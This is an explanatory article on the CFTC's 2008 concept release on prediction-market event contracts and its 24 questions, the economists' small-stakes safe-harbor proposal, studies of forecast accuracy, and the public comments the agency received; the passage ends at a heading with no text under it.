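# The CFTC's 2008 concept release on event contracts and the economists' proposal for a safe harbor

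## What the CFTC asked in 2008, and the law behind the questions

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the United States agency that regulates futures and related contracts. Congress created it in 1974 to administer the Commodity Exchange Act, which grew out of a 1922 law on grain trading. In a futures contract, two parties agree now on the terms of a later sale or payment. A farmer can use one to lock in a price for a crop, and others can use the market's prices to estimate what the crop will sell for.

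In May 2008 the CFTC asked the public what it should do about event contracts, the contracts that people trade on prediction markets. Their payout depends on an uncertain event, so observers can read their prices as forecasts. The agency asked in a concept release, a nonbinding request for public comment that comes before any proposed rule. In the same month 22 scholars, most of them economists, argued in the journal *Science* for legal protection of small-stakes prediction markets. The agency received 31 comments and took no further action at that time, according to its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Congress and the agency both returned to the subject between 2008 and 2026. On December 4, 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts that involve certain listed activities, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event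 Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

The CFTC issued its *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008) on May 1, published it in the Federal Register on May 7 and took comments until July 7. The release gives a simple example of an event contract, which pays its buyer $100 if a particular person runs for president in 2012 and nothing otherwise. If traders think the chance is about 17 percent, the contract will trade at around $17. At that price a buyer would gain $83 with probability 0.17 and lose $17 with probability 0.83, so the expected profit is zero. At $12, anyone who believed the chance was 17 percent would expect to make $5 by buying, and the buying would push the price up. The price is therefore a rough consensus estimate of the probability, which is why people with no money in the market may still want to look at it.

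Since 2005, the agency's staff had received many requests for guidance on whether it was proper to offer or trade event contracts. The CFTC's acting chairman, Walter Lukken, gave further reasons for the release in its announcement (CFTC, 2008). He said event markets were growing and changing fast and raised hard questions, including what public purpose overseeing them would serve and "what differentiates these markets from pure gambling outside the CFTC's jurisdiction".

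### The markets of 2008

Faculty at the University of Iowa ran the Iowa Electronic Markets, the best-known real-money prediction market in the country. Traders there could buy two types of contract on the 2008 presidential election. A vote-share contract paid $1 multiplied by the candidate's share of the two-party popular vote, so a 40 percent share paid 40 cents. A winner-take-all contract paid $1 if the candidate got more popular votes than the opponent, and nothing otherwise. The CFTC said that data from some of these contracts had arguably forecast better than professional polls.

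The Iowa market had no license. It operated under no-action letters, in which agency staff say they will not recommend enforcement if the recipient keeps to stated conditions. The agency's index of the correspondence, *No-Action Letters Concerning the University of Iowa's Iowa Electronic Markets* (CFTC, 2005), lists two, dated February 5, 1992 and June 18, 1993. The organizers' earlier American markets had operated only in Iowa, where the state Attorney General's office had assured them that they were not breaking state law. They wrote to the CFTC because they planned to admit traders from anywhere in the country for the 1992 election, with about 20 universities taking part. In reply, CFTC staff relied on the market's academic purpose and on the fact that the professors in charge took no pay. Nobody could put in more than $500, and most participants put in no more than $25.

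The 1993 letter replaced the first one and covered contracts on elections, economic indicators and some exchange rates. It kept the $500 limit but applied it to each submarket, and it capped the number of traders in a submarket at between 1,000 and 2,000. When staff later considered a similar project from New Zealand, the CFTC (2014) described the caps as 2,000 traders for any one election and 1,000 for an economic indicator. The university could not make a profit.

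HedgeStreet, a for-profit company founded in 2000, instead became a designated contract market on February 18, 2004, according to the CFTC (2004). A designated contract market is an exchange the agency has approved to offer futures and similar contracts to the general public. HedgeStreet sold small all-or-nothing contracts over the internet, and CFTC staff noted in a letter to the company that many of them concerned things with no cash market. By the spring of 2008, however, many of its contracts looked conventional. HedgeStreet's *Amendment to the Minimum Tick Size for Certain Binary Contracts* (2008) concerned contracts on crude oil, exchange rates, gold and silver. The concept release excluded contracts like these from the term "event contract" because they follow market prices and the CFTC unambiguously regulated them. So although HedgeStreet was the only approved exchange in this part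 of the market, its example did little to clarify the law for anyone who wanted to trade on elections or scientific discoveries.

The release also cited Intrade, a commercial prediction market that operated from abroad. An American company that wanted to run a similar market at home had to worry about gambling law as well as the CFTC. States regulate gambling, and in 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which targets payments to illegal online betting businesses. In May 2008, the law firm Arnold & Porter warned clients in *CFTC Considers Regulation of Prediction Markets* that a contract outside the CFTC's authority might fall under state gambling laws or the federal restrictions on internet gambling.

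### Why nobody was sure who had jurisdiction

Event contracts can resemble either of two instruments the CFTC has authority over, futures and commodity options. The $100 contract on a candidacy looks like an option because it pays a fixed sum or nothing, depending on whether one event occurs. A vote-share contract looks more like a future because its value moves with the vote share. In both cases, the agency's authority depends on whether what underlies the contract is a commodity.

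The *Commodity Exchange Act* defines "commodity" as any of a list of farm products (such as wheat, eggs, Irish potatoes and frozen concentrated orange juice), all other goods and articles except onions, and any service, right or interest on which futures are "presently or in the future dealt in". The last part is nearly circular, because something off the list becomes a commodity if people trade futures on it, or might come to. The CFTC read this to mean that an interest counts if it can reasonably underlie a futures contract, and it cited a Texas federal court that had treated the matter as a question of fact in a case about West Coast natural gas. That reading left open whether an election or a celebrity wedding can "reasonably" underlie a futures contract, which was more or less what people were asking the agency.

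Another definition, added to the Act in 2000, was easier to apply to event contracts. It created a category called "excluded commodity", which is still a commodity but was excluded from the Act's rules for certain private trades among large institutions. The category includes interest rates, currencies and inflation indices. It also includes any occurrence or contingency that meets two conditions: the parties to the contract cannot control it, and it is associated with a financial, commercial or economic consequence. Read broadly, the second condition covers nearly everything, since a presidential election moves markets and a celebrity marriage sells magazines. Read narrowly, it requires the consequence to be direct and predictable, and many event contracts do not meet it.

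Agency staff had so far leaned toward the narrow reading. Since 1992 regulated exchanges had listed contracts on regional insured property losses, bankruptcy counts, temperature, corporate mergers and corporate credit events. None of these is a price, but staff had accepted the contracts because each of these things had generally recognized and predictable economic consequences. One contract at the Chicago Board of Trade, for example, paid a fixed amount if insured property damage in a region passed $10 billion within a set period.

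Against these the CFTC set the event contracts that its staff had reviewed, and sorted them, "albeit imperfectly", into three groups:

- Narrow commercial measures and events, such as one farmer's crop yield, a change of corporate officers or a company's purchase of assets.
- Environmental measures and events, such as the volatility of rainfall, or the formation of a certain type of storm in a certain region, where these do not predictably track commodity prices or the wider economy.
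- General measures and events, meaning everything else: the hours Americans spend in traffic, a candidate's vote share, the adoption of a constitutional amendment, a decision by two celebrities to marry.

The CFTC's categories were less distinct than they seem. Temperature volatility appears both among the contracts already on regulated exchanges and among the environmental examples, and it is hard to see why a corporate merger should have predictable economic consequences when a corporate asset purchase has only narrow ones. The agency separated the categories by judging how strongly an event correlates with prices or broad economic activity, but it had no published threshold for that correlation.

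### The economic purpose test

Before 2000 the agency had another way to screen contracts. From 1974 an exchange needed approval for each new futures contract, and had to show that trading in it would not be contrary to the public interest. The House had wanted to require proof of commercial usefulness, while the Senate preferred the broader public-interest wording. The conference committee adopted the Senate's wording on the understanding that it included the House's idea. The economic purpose test came from that understanding. It required a futures contract to be useful for hedging (offsetting a business risk) or for pricing goods. The agency's 1975 guidance required an exchange to show that commercial users could reasonably be expected to use the contract in one of these ways more than occasionally.

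It is unclear how much the test mattered in practice, and the agency's own accounts conflict. In 2008 the CFTC wrote that it had used the test to prohibit certain contracts, but it gave no example. In 2026 it wrote that no such standard had ever been used to prohibit a futures contract, and it listed many contracts it had approved under the test, from stock indices to barge freight rates and Atlanta temperatures. An advisory committee appointed by the agency had already questioned the test in 1976. The committee argued that any actively traded futures contract would probably bring economic benefits unless it had some flaw, and that requiring proof in advance would hamper innovation.

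Congress repealed the test in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. Exchanges could then list a new contract by certifying to the agency that it complied with the law. This removed an obstacle for prediction markets, because a contract used mainly to produce a forecast might well have failed a test based on hedging and pricing goods.

But the test had never defined the limits of the agency's jurisdiction. As the CFTC explained, a futures contract that failed the test was still a futures contract. Exchanges could not list it, and because futures had to trade on exchanges, it could not legally trade anywhere. The repeal therefore widened what an exchange could list but did not settle whether a contract on an election is a futures contract or commodity option.

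### The legal routes open to the agency

The CFTC could have answered the requests for guidance in several ways, only some of which would have protected a prediction market from state gambling law. Under Section 12(e) of the Commodity Exchange Act, federal law preempts (displaces) state and local gaming laws for transactions on a CFTC-regulated market and for transactions that the agency has exempted under Section 4(c).

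Full exchange regulation was the ordinary route, and the one HedgeStreet took. An operator applies to become a designated contract market, and the Commission itself decides. The Commission must settle, at least implicitly, whether it has jurisdiction, because the status exists for trading instruments that the Act covers. A designated operator gets preemption but also takes on heavy duties. Arnold & Porter mentioned registration, inspections, supervising members and traders, and keeping records and audit trails. For a market where people stake $20 at a time, the cost of compliance could easily exceed any revenue.

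A staff no-action letter is much easier to get, because staff rather than the commissioners decide, and they can leave jurisdiction open, as they did for Iowa. But it offers weak protection. The 1992 letter expressed the view of one division, which was not necessarily the Commission's. CFTC staff gave no opinion on whether the market violated state law, did not excuse any violation, and told the professors to find out for themselves whether institutions in other states could take part. Staff can also change their minds, and in the 2014 letter for the New Zealand project they reserved the power to modify, suspend or terminate the relief at their discretion.

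The Commission could also have issued a general policy statement describing when it would not act against event contracts. In 1989 it issued one for swaps, which are private contracts in which two parties exchange payments, describing the conditions under which it would not treat them as illegal futures. Like a staff letter, a policy statement need not settle jurisdiction, but it carries more weight because it comes from the commissioners. State gambling law would still have applied, because a policy statement is neither an exchange designation nor a Section 4(c) exemption.

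Section 4(c) lets the CFTC exempt a class of transactions from parts of the Act. The U.S. Code's *Regulation of futures trading and foreign transactions* (2010) generally makes it unlawful to deal in futures off a designated exchange unless the Commission has granted such an exemption. Congress created the power in 1992, largely to give swaps a firmer legal footing than the 1989 statement had. The Commission must find that an exemption is consistent with the public interest, but it does not first have to decide whether the Act covers the transactions. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text said expressly that the agency could go directly to an exemption where jurisdiction over a novel instrument was not straightforward. The Commission could also attach conditions and apply them to a whole class of products, in effect writing a small rulebook for that class.

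Preemption makes this route unusual. Under Section 12(e), codified at *7 USC 16*, federal law displaces state gaming law for a transaction exempted under Section 4(c), "regardless of whether" the Act otherwise covers that transaction. General state laws against fraud still apply. The CFTC could therefore have exempted a class of event contracts from state gambling laws without deciding that it had jurisdiction over them. This was the best outcome available to operators and probably the worst for state gambling regulators. But the exemptive power in Section 4(c) refers only to futures, and most event contracts at the time looked like options. For options, the CFTC pointed to comparable authority in Section 4c(b), which the preemption clause does not list.

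Finally, the CFTC could have declared that some event contracts were outside its jurisdiction. Arnold & Porter observed that some people might interpret such a declaration as allowing state or federal gambling law to apply.

### The 24 questions

The CFTC asked the public 24 numbered questions under four headings: public interest, jurisdiction, legal implementation and market participants. The first reactions among people who followed prediction markets were mixed. In *What Good Are Prediction Markets?*, the economist Michael Giberson (2008) collected several of them. David Pennock was excited, Chris Masse was more reserved, and Chris Hibbert thought the industry would do better if the agency waited. Giberson was encouraged because he thought uncertainty about the CFTC's role was already holding back the American industry, and operators could challenge an overly restrictive answer in court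 or appeal to Congress.

Questions 1 to 3 concerned the value of information. The agency asked what public interests event contracts serve when people trade them mainly to pool information rather than to manage commercial risk, and how those interests fit the purposes of the Act, which Congress had named as managing price risk, discovering prices and disseminating them. An election market's forecast takes the form of a price, but it is not the price of any good that a business buys or sells. Whether event contracts fit the Act's purposes therefore depends on whether "price discovery" includes such forecasts or only the prices of goods like wheat. In question 3 the agency also asked how one could objectively calculate the social value of the information, and whether that value should affect its decision to play a role at all. The value of a forecast depends on who uses it and what they would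 have done without it, so it would be hard to calculate for each contract.

Twelve of the questions, most of the list, were about jurisdiction. In several, the CFTC asked for criteria for identifying an event contract, distinguishing it from ordinary futures and options, and deciding when an event has an "economic consequence" in the sense of the statute. In questions 7 and 8 it asked whether to define its jurisdiction by a test of commercial risk management or pricing, or by some test of economic purpose. This would have revived the old test in a new role. Before 2000, a contract without an economic purpose was illegal, but the CFTC still had jurisdiction over it. Under the version raised in 2008, such a contract would have fallen outside the agency's jurisdiction and been left to the states, quite possibly to be treated as a bet.

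Question 12 put Lukken's gambling question in legal form. The agency wanted objective and readily identifiable factors that would separate contracts fit for federal oversight from the functional equivalent of gambling. The payoff cannot be one of those factors, because a person who pays $17 for a contract worth $100 if a candidate runs has the same cash flows as one who stakes $17 with a bookmaker at the matching odds. Any difference has to lie in what traders use the contract for, in what other people can learn from the price, or perhaps in how the market sets the price. Each of these is a matter of degree, and the first depends on the trader as much as on the contract.

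In question 13 the CFTC explained the effect of Section 12(e) and asked what would follow from preempting state gaming laws. The next two questions covered subjects that might call for a ban whatever the answers on jurisdiction. In question 14 the agency asked whether it should prohibit contracts on assassinations or terrorist activities altogether because of how society would see them and what effect they might have. In question 15 it asked whether to ban, or at least treat separately, political contracts and others with outcomes of special importance. Both times it asked what the legal basis would be. It had reason to ask, because Congress had removed the public-interest test for new contracts in 2000 and did not give the agency a specific power over such subjects until the Special Rule of 2010. The question on politics was also awkward because the agency's main evidence that event contracts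 could benefit the public came from the presidential markets in Iowa.

Questions 20 to 24 dealt with market participants. The CFTC asked whether ordinary customers should trade on regulated event markets when it might be unable to monitor the underlying events, what protections they would need, and whether brokers should be able to trade for them. It also asked what kinds of misconduct would be peculiar to these markets and what else might strain its oversight, given its limited resources. Watching for people who can influence the date of a celebrity's wedding is different from watching for attempts to corner the wheat market. Giberson doubted that retail traders in event markets needed special protection from the CFTC, and expected existing anti-fraud and consumer law to be enough.

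In questions 16 to 19, on implementation, the agency asked whether it should use a Section 4(c) exemption, and whether staff no-action letters or a policy statement would be a better way to give certainty. It also asked whether some event contracts belonged on markets with lighter rules than those for designated contract markets, and named three candidates: markets run solely for academic or research purposes, markets that companies set up internally, and markets whose contracts have an "exceedingly low" face value. Question 19 asked for the benefits and drawbacks of letting other markets operate under conditions like Iowa's. Those conditions were small stakes, a limited number of traders, an academic purpose and no profit, and staff had never had to say which of them were essential. A company willing to cap stakes at $500 but hoping to make a profit could not tell from the letters whether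 it might qualify for the same treatment.

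## The economists' proposal for a small-stakes safe harbor

A year before the CFTC asked whether other markets should operate under conditions like Iowa's, a group of scholars proposed a list of such conditions. They wanted the agency to create a safe harbor that would protect a small-stakes prediction market from legal action as long as its operator met the conditions.

### From an economic purpose test to a safe harbor

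The idea grew out of a broader plan by the economists Hahn and Tetlock, who circulated a first version in 2004. *A new approach for regulating information markets* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2006) proposed that the CFTC regulate economically useful prediction markets instead of the states. Exchanges would certify their own contracts, as they already did for futures, but each contract would also have to pass an economic purpose test. It would pass if it was likely to offer significant opportunities for financial hedging, or if its price was likely to provide valuable information for improving economic decisions. The second criterion is broader than anything in the test Congress had repealed in 2000, and a contract on an election or an epidemic could meet it.

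Contracts that passed would be exempt from state gambling law, and the rest would be left to state gaming commissions. The CFTC asked about much the same arrangement in questions 7 and 8 of its release.

Hahn and Tetlock applied the test to contracts from TradeSports, a betting exchange based outside the United States. They thought contracts on major elections probably met both criteria. A contract on the capture of Osama bin Laden also passed, because it could help policymakers. A contract on Michael Jackson's trial probably met neither criterion, but one on which Supreme Court justice would leave the bench probably met the second. Bets on the winner of a game usually failed, although Hahn and Tetlock thought a market on the economic impact of a proposed baseball stadium in Washington could be quite useful to local businesses. These verdicts are mostly plausible, but someone at the CFTC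 would have had to judge how useful each forecast was. Hahn and Tetlock accepted that the agency might have to start by judging contracts case by case.

The safe harbor developed from one of the plan's exemptions. Hahn and Tetlock suggested exempting markets that limit the size of investments, as Iowa did, so that exchanges could experiment without risking serious harm to traders. In a footnote, they considered limiting this exemption to academics at non-profit institutions but preferred a broader one that would also allow experiments "in the for-profit world." The later proposal adopted the narrower version, replaced the two-part test with a looser limit on subject matter, and relied mainly on restricting who could run a market and how much anyone could stake.

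### The order of events

The proposal first appeared in May 2007, when the AEI-Brookings Joint Center for Regulatory Studies, a Washington research center, published it with 25 signatories. Arrow, Sunder and colleagues (2007) argued in *Statement on Prediction Markets* that a safe harbor for certain small-stakes markets would stimulate innovation in their design and use. Giberson (2007) reported the proposal on May 8 in *Economists Seek Safe Harbor for Small Stakes Prediction Markets*. On May 11, Tetlock and Hahn (2007) explained it to a general audience in *When Gambling Is Good* and noted that four Nobel laureates in economics had endorsed it: Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman, Thomas Schelling and Vernon Smith.

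The CFTC issued its release on May 1, 2008, and the *Science* article came out on May 16. The article's 22 authors did not include Kahneman, Charles Plott or Shyam Sunder, who had signed the 2007 statement. The article cites the release in its eighteenth note, so the release cannot have been a response to the article. The CFTC's *Comment File for Federal Register Release 73 FR 25669* (2008) lists a letter from Smith dated May 2, two weeks before the article came out.

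No available source shows that the 2007 statement influenced the agency. The CFTC said it issued the release because its staff had been receiving requests for guidance since 2005, two years before the statement. The release's footnotes cite earlier work by seven of the signatories, including Hahn and Tetlock, but not the statement. The academic, internal and low-value markets listed in Question 16 closely match the ones the economists had in mind. But Iowa's market was already academic and low in value, and several large companies already ran internal markets, so the agency could have drawn up that list on its own.

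Agency staff probably already knew the economists' arguments. Hahn and Tetlock had discussed the extent of the agency's powers with CFTC lawyers before publishing their 2006 article. In *Economists Petition on Prediction Markets* (2007), a discussion on the blog Midas Oracle, the commenter Jason Ruspini wrote that the CFTC was familiar with the case and had ruled out a no-action decision. The economist Robin Hanson, who signed both documents, announced the article in *Lobbying for Prediction Markets* (2008) and called the CFTC's request for comments a coincidence.

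### The terms

Three kinds of operator would be eligible under the *Science* proposal:

- Non-profit research institutions, such as universities and think tanks, that wanted to run exchanges similar to Iowa's.
- Government agencies doing similar research.
- Private businesses and non-profits not mainly engaged in research, which could run only internal markets for their own employees or contractors.

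In every case the stakes would be small. The economists admitted that any definition of "small" was somewhat arbitrary and suggested that one participant's total deposits should not exceed "perhaps something like $2000 per year". Iowa's limit was $500 but applied to each submarket separately, so the proposed limit was more generous in some ways and stricter in others. Iowa also capped the number of traders, which the economists did not ask for.

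The exchanges would be non-profit but could charge modest fees to cover their administrative and regulatory costs. Brokers and paid advisers could not take part, so nobody would earn a commission by selling contracts to vulnerable customers. The exchanges would regulate themselves, which would mean making reasonable efforts to prevent fraud and manipulation, and they would have to tell customers about the risks. Researchers could vary fees, liquidity requirements and incentives against manipulation to learn which designs forecast best.

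The economists proposed that the CFTC allow contracts on any "economically meaningful event". They gave political events, environmental risks and economic indicators as examples, and wrote that sports results would presumably be left out.

The economists considered a staff no-action letter a limited and possibly inadequate safe harbor, so they urged the CFTC to look at formal rules or guidance approved by the commissioners. They also wanted Congress to cover any costs the agency incurred in promoting innovation, and to find another legal framework if the agency's existing powers proved too weak. In particular, they wanted Congress to specify that a no-action letter or something similar preempts overlapping state and federal laws against gambling. A year earlier, Tetlock and Hahn had wanted Congress to take that step only if the benefits of these markets proved as large as the two expected.

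Applied to the markets of 2008, the terms give these results:

| Market | Would it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | Yes | A university runs it without profit, for small stakes, on elections and economic indicators |
| A company's internal market on product sales | Yes | Only employees or contractors trade |
| Intrade | No | It is a commercial exchange, open to the public, with no cap on investments |
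| HedgeStreet | No | It is a for-profit exchange, though it already had CFTC approval and could carry on without a safe harbor |
| A university's $20 market on the Super Bowl | Presumably not | The subject is a sports result |

Even Iowa does not fit the proposal perfectly, because a trader who put the maximum of $500 into each of five submarkets would have $2,500 at stake, over the suggested annual cap. Intrade could not have qualified by adopting the cap, because it would still have been a business serving the public. HedgeStreet shows why the economists thought ordinary regulation was not enough. Besides the cost of compliance, Tetlock and Hahn pointed out that approved for-profit exchanges could offer only contracts with a clear economic function, which ruled out contracts on elections.

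The Super Bowl's exclusion is the hardest to explain from the wording. The game fills hotels and sells a great deal of advertising, so it is economically meaningful in the ordinary sense. The economists left sports out to keep gambling markets out of the safe harbor, which the phrase "economically meaningful" does not do by itself.

### How good were the forecasts?

The economists based their case on the markets' accuracy. Their main evidence was a chart of the Iowa vote-share markets in the presidential elections of 1988, 1992, 1996 and 2000. In the week before the election, the market's average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for the final Gallup poll. Its average error 150 days before the election was about 5 points. They wrote that polls treated as predictions did much worse at that stage. Elsewhere, Hahn and Tetlock had reported that Iowa's prices were more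 accurate than the polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and that an internal market at Hewlett-Packard was more accurate than the official forecast of printer sales 15 times out of 16.

Four elections are a small sample for a difference of 0.6 points. The comparison also has a problem, which the political scientists Erikson and Wlezien (2008) explained the same month in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?* A market price is a forecast of the result on Election Day, while a poll measures what voters prefer on the day it is taken. Early poll leads tend to shrink, and an informed person would allow for this when forecasting from a poll. The fair comparison is between the market price and that forecast.

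To construct that forecast they took national polls going back to 1952 and estimated a separate equation for each of the 200 days before an election:

V = α + βP

Here P is the incumbent party's share in the polls minus 50, and V is its share of the actual two-party vote minus 50. For each election they used only data from earlier ones, which an observer at the time could have had. In the equations for 2004, β was below 0.4 at the start of the period and about 0.8 by the end. If β is 0.4 and α is zero, a candidate with 60 percent in the polls should expect about 54 percent of the vote.

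Over the five elections from 1988 to 2004, the Iowa market's price missed the result by a daily average of 2.41 points and raw polls missed by 4.46, so the market's supporters were right that it beat raw polls. But projections based on the latest poll missed by only 2.13 points, and weekly averages of those projections missed by about 1.7. The market did worst against the projections early in the campaign, the period when the economists had found its record especially impressive.

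Erikson and Wlezien found a larger gap in Iowa's winner-take-all markets. On 87 percent of days, the probabilities they calculated from polls were closer to the outcome than the market prices were. They concluded that traders overestimated how much a campaign could still change and so paid too much for long shots. This matters because the economists, like the CFTC, treated prices as probabilities.

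Erikson and Wlezien also had only five elections, and the market beat the latest-poll projections in two of them, 1996 and 2000. A later study of the 2008 and 2012 elections, *Prediction markets vs polls*, found that markets outperformed polls and that adjusting the polls did not improve them. Erikson and Wlezien's objection still weakens the argument from Iowa, because prediction markets face the most competition in presidential elections. A market may add more on questions that don't have fifty years of polls behind them, such as whether a new drug will succeed or when a product will launch. The economists' wish to experiment makes more sense for those questions than for another presidential race.

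Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, studied economic forecasts from Kalshi, a CFTC-approved exchange that opened in 2021. On the day of each inflation release, the median forecast from Kalshi's prices missed headline consumer price inflation by an average of 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of forecasters. They found no significant difference for core inflation or unemployment. For Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, Kalshi's median was exactly right on the day of every meeting, while futures prices were off by an average of 0.01 points, mostly because of one meeting in September 2024.

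These results support the economists' general claim that market prices can match or improve on conventional forecasts. They support the safe harbor itself less strongly, because Diercks and colleagues put Kalshi's maximum exposure at $7 million per market, 3,500 times the deposit cap the economists suggested.

### Objections to the limits

The cap protects traders, since nobody could lose more than about $2,000 in a year, but it also makes the markets of little use as insurance. At 50 cents a contract, $2,000 buys a payout of $4,000 if the event happens. At 10 cents, it buys a payout of $20,000, which might help a household but not a company worried about a change in the law. The economists conceded this and hoped that small markets would serve as proofs of concept for larger ones under other rules.

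A cap may also make the forecasts worse. Alex Forshaw, another commenter in the Midas Oracle discussion, argued that traders have no reason to gather information worth more than the amount they can deposit. He thought Iowa's forecasts were already worse than those of the large commercial exchanges, but he gave no figures. Erikson and Wlezien likewise thought that Intrade, which had no limit on investments, was arguably more efficient than Iowa. If so, a small-stakes experiment could fail because of its cap, and regulators might wrongly conclude that prediction markets do not work.

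The legal protection was also uncertain. Because a no-action letter leaves state gambling law in force, the economists turned to Congress, but they did not mention that the CFTC could already displace that law through a Section 4(c) exemption. A post on Midas Oracle pointed this out. Section 4(c) allows exemptions only for contracts between "appropriate persons", mostly large institutions, but one clause lets the agency add other people if suitable regulatory protections apply. Small stakes and low fees could count as those protections, in which case the cap would also give the CFTC a legal reason to let ordinary people trade. The post added that a small non-profit exchange might arguably not need a safe harbor, especially in states where a contest counts as gambling only if chance outweighs skill.

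The non-profit rule drew the loudest complaints. Chris Masse, who blogged at Midas Oracle, reprinted the terms in *The American Enterprise Institutes proposals to legalize real-money prediction markets* (2008) and called on readers to fight for for-profit exchanges. He thought the famous signatories were wrong about this. A year earlier, Forshaw had argued that a market needs many traders before its prices are informative, and that attracting them takes years of spending on software, support and advertising, which few people will do if they cannot profit from it. He also dismissed internal company markets as mostly redundant, since a company already pays its employees to share what they know, but Masse disagreed.

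Steven Levitt, the economist known for *Freakonomics*, refused to sign the 2007 statement because he thought it did not go far enough. According to Techdirt's *Steven Levitt On The Move To Legalize Prediction Markets* (2007), he objected that it made an exception for socially useful markets, which he saw no reason to separate from gambling. His position avoids the trouble with the Super Bowl, but it gives up the argument most likely to persuade the CFTC, which Congress had not created to regulate gambling.

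Hanson answered the critics in one sentence of *Lobbying for Prediction Markets*, writing that endorsing the proposal meant only that "I estimate this change to improve on the status quo". Masse replied that the signatories should have published the plan they really wanted and attached the compromise as a fallback. Hanson's reasoning is sound up to a point, since a person can support a small improvement while hoping for a bigger one, but a regulator who read the article could not tell which limits the 22 authors believed in and which they merely tolerated. At least two of them, Hahn and Tetlock, had earlier said in print that they would prefer something broader than the non-profit rule.

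## What the 31 comments asked for

The CFTC received 27 of the 31 comments by July 8, 2008, the day after its deadline. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and bonds, and the Coalition for Internal Markets filed in early September. The CFA Institute Centre for Financial Market Integrity, part of a professional association of financial analysts, filed in December, and Microsoft filed in April 2009. The comments total nearly 190 pages, based on the page counts in the CFTC's index.

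The 31 comments contain fewer than 31 independent opinions. Chris Masse and Robin Hanson each wrote twice. Tom W. Bell, a law professor at Chapman University, filed one comment alone and another with 18 cosigners, one of whom had also written separately. The *Science* article had 22 authors, five of whom appear in the file. Vernon Smith and Hanson wrote for themselves, Robert Litan signed Bell's joint comment, and Forrest Nelson and George Neumann were on the board of the Iowa Electronic Markets, which filed a three-page comment.

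In its release, the CFTC invited state regulators to comment and asked, in question 13, about overriding state gambling laws. The index lists no state gambling regulator among the commenters.

### Lighter rules for markets that produce forecasts

Smith filed first. *Chris Masses first comment to the CFTC on event markets (prediction markets)* (Masse, 2008) restates one of Smith's points, that prediction markets have high social value because they pool information and turn it into forecasts. Hanson tried to work out what rules would follow from that. He filed letters on July 4 and July 7, and *Chris Masses second comment to the CFTC on event markets (prediction markets)* (Masse, 2008) reprints the later one.

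Hanson left the question of the agency's legal powers to lawyers and began with history. The law had once treated most speculation as gambling, but made exceptions where enough traders had a more sympathetic motive. Securities markets let business managers hedge their ownership, insurance covers individual risks, and futures cover risks that many people share. Until recently, he wrote, hardly anyone had accepted collecting information as a sufficient reason for a market to exist. He wanted separate rules for markets that exist for that reason, and saw no reason why the CFTC should not offer one of the first places to try them.

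Hanson saw scale as the main difference between hedging markets and markets that collect information. People in a hedging market trade sums that are large relative to their wealth, so the market can bear an approval process that Hanson had heard costs about $1 million. A market that collects information only has to offer people enough money to take part, and a few tens of dollars had been enough in laboratory experiments. Suppose a forecast is worth $1,000 to society. Nobody can realize that value if approval costs more than a few hundred dollars, and at $1 million the cost is a thousand times the benefit. A million such forecasts, each on a different topic, would together be worth $1 billion. Hanson gave no evidence that a million such topics exist, but his argument for cheap approval applies to any forecast of modest value.

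Cheap approval would also attract gambling businesses, and Hanson considered several ways to keep them out. He thought that caps on stakes and on the number of traders, like those in Iowa, prevented large hedging markets but did little to stop gambling. Sorting markets by topic would take continuous effort, although the agency could use an existing legal distinction and permit topics on which speech is strongly protected. Others had proposed giving more latitude to tax-exempt, research and government bodies, but Hanson called it "mostly wishful thinking" to expect those bodies to run more informative markets. These were the main limits in the *Science* article he had signed two months earlier.

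Under Hanson's own test, the CFTC would permit a market if a sponsor ensured that traders did not, on average, lose money by taking part. The sponsor could not charge the usual fees for depositing, trading and withdrawing, or make traders look at advertisements, which Hanson also counted as a charge. A sponsor could go further and subsidize the market through an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. If the program sells a contract for 50 cents and a trader knows that the event is 80 percent likely, the trader expects to gain 30 cents at the sponsor's expense. A sponsor who accepts such losses presumably wants the forecast, whereas gambling businesses make their money from what they charge their customers.

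But a sponsor might be paying for something else, such as advertising. A brewery could offer a free market on the Super Bowl, and the market would pass the test. Hanson anticipated a related problem, that a forecast might be worth far more to its sponsor than to society, and suggested exceptions if the agency could identify classes of such cases. He did not want the agency to ban every market that failed the test, because people often leave it to others to pay for information that everyone can use. In his conclusion, which he also posted on Overcoming Bias as *CFTC Event Market Comment*, he asked only that the agency presume a high social value when a sponsor pays.

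Masse objected that only the accuracy of an exchange's forecasts mattered. In a reply that Masse published, Hanson wrote that he had taken the release as a request for help with a difficult political problem, since the public and Congress were wary of legalizing gambling by accident. He added that he would legalize gambling in general if it were up to him.

The joint comment was more modest. Its 19 signers included Chris Hibbert and Giberson, who published the text in *Prediction Market Petitioners Urge Cftc to "First, Do No Harm"*. Above all, they asked the CFTC to do no harm. They thought the wrong rules could stifle event markets, and that the agency should do no more than protect qualifying markets from state law through federal preemption.

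The signers also wanted the CFTC, at a minimum, to extend no-action relief like Iowa's to other institutions that ran markets for academic and experimental purposes and charged no trading commissions. If the CFTC insisted on a cap, they wanted it to be much higher than $500 per trader, and they argued that even a $5,000 cap would rule out significant hedging. This is true for large companies but doubtful for small ones, since $5,000 spent at 10 cents a contract could pay out $50,000.

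The signers opposed limiting this relief to tax-exempt operators. They argued that the CFTC had apparently cared only that Iowa did not plan to profit from commissions, and that a taxpaying company could meet the same condition. But the CFTC said in its release that the relief depended partly on an assurance that Iowa would receive no profit "or other form of compensation" from its activities. A company could perhaps have met that condition too, but would have had little reason to run a market. Litan had endorsed a non-profit rule in *Science* in May, and by July he had also publicly opposed a limit to tax-exempt operators.

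Finally, the signers asked for clear limits on the CFTC's jurisdiction, so that an operator who found the rules too heavy could change its business model to fall outside them. For example, the CFTC might disclaim authority over markets open only to members of a particular firm, or over markets that do not support significant hedging. The signers argued that regulators rarely get a clear signal that they have gone too far, because an industry can decline for many reasons. If many operators moved outside the CFTC's jurisdiction, the agency would learn that its rules were too strict.

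### Ordinary exchange regulation, with profits

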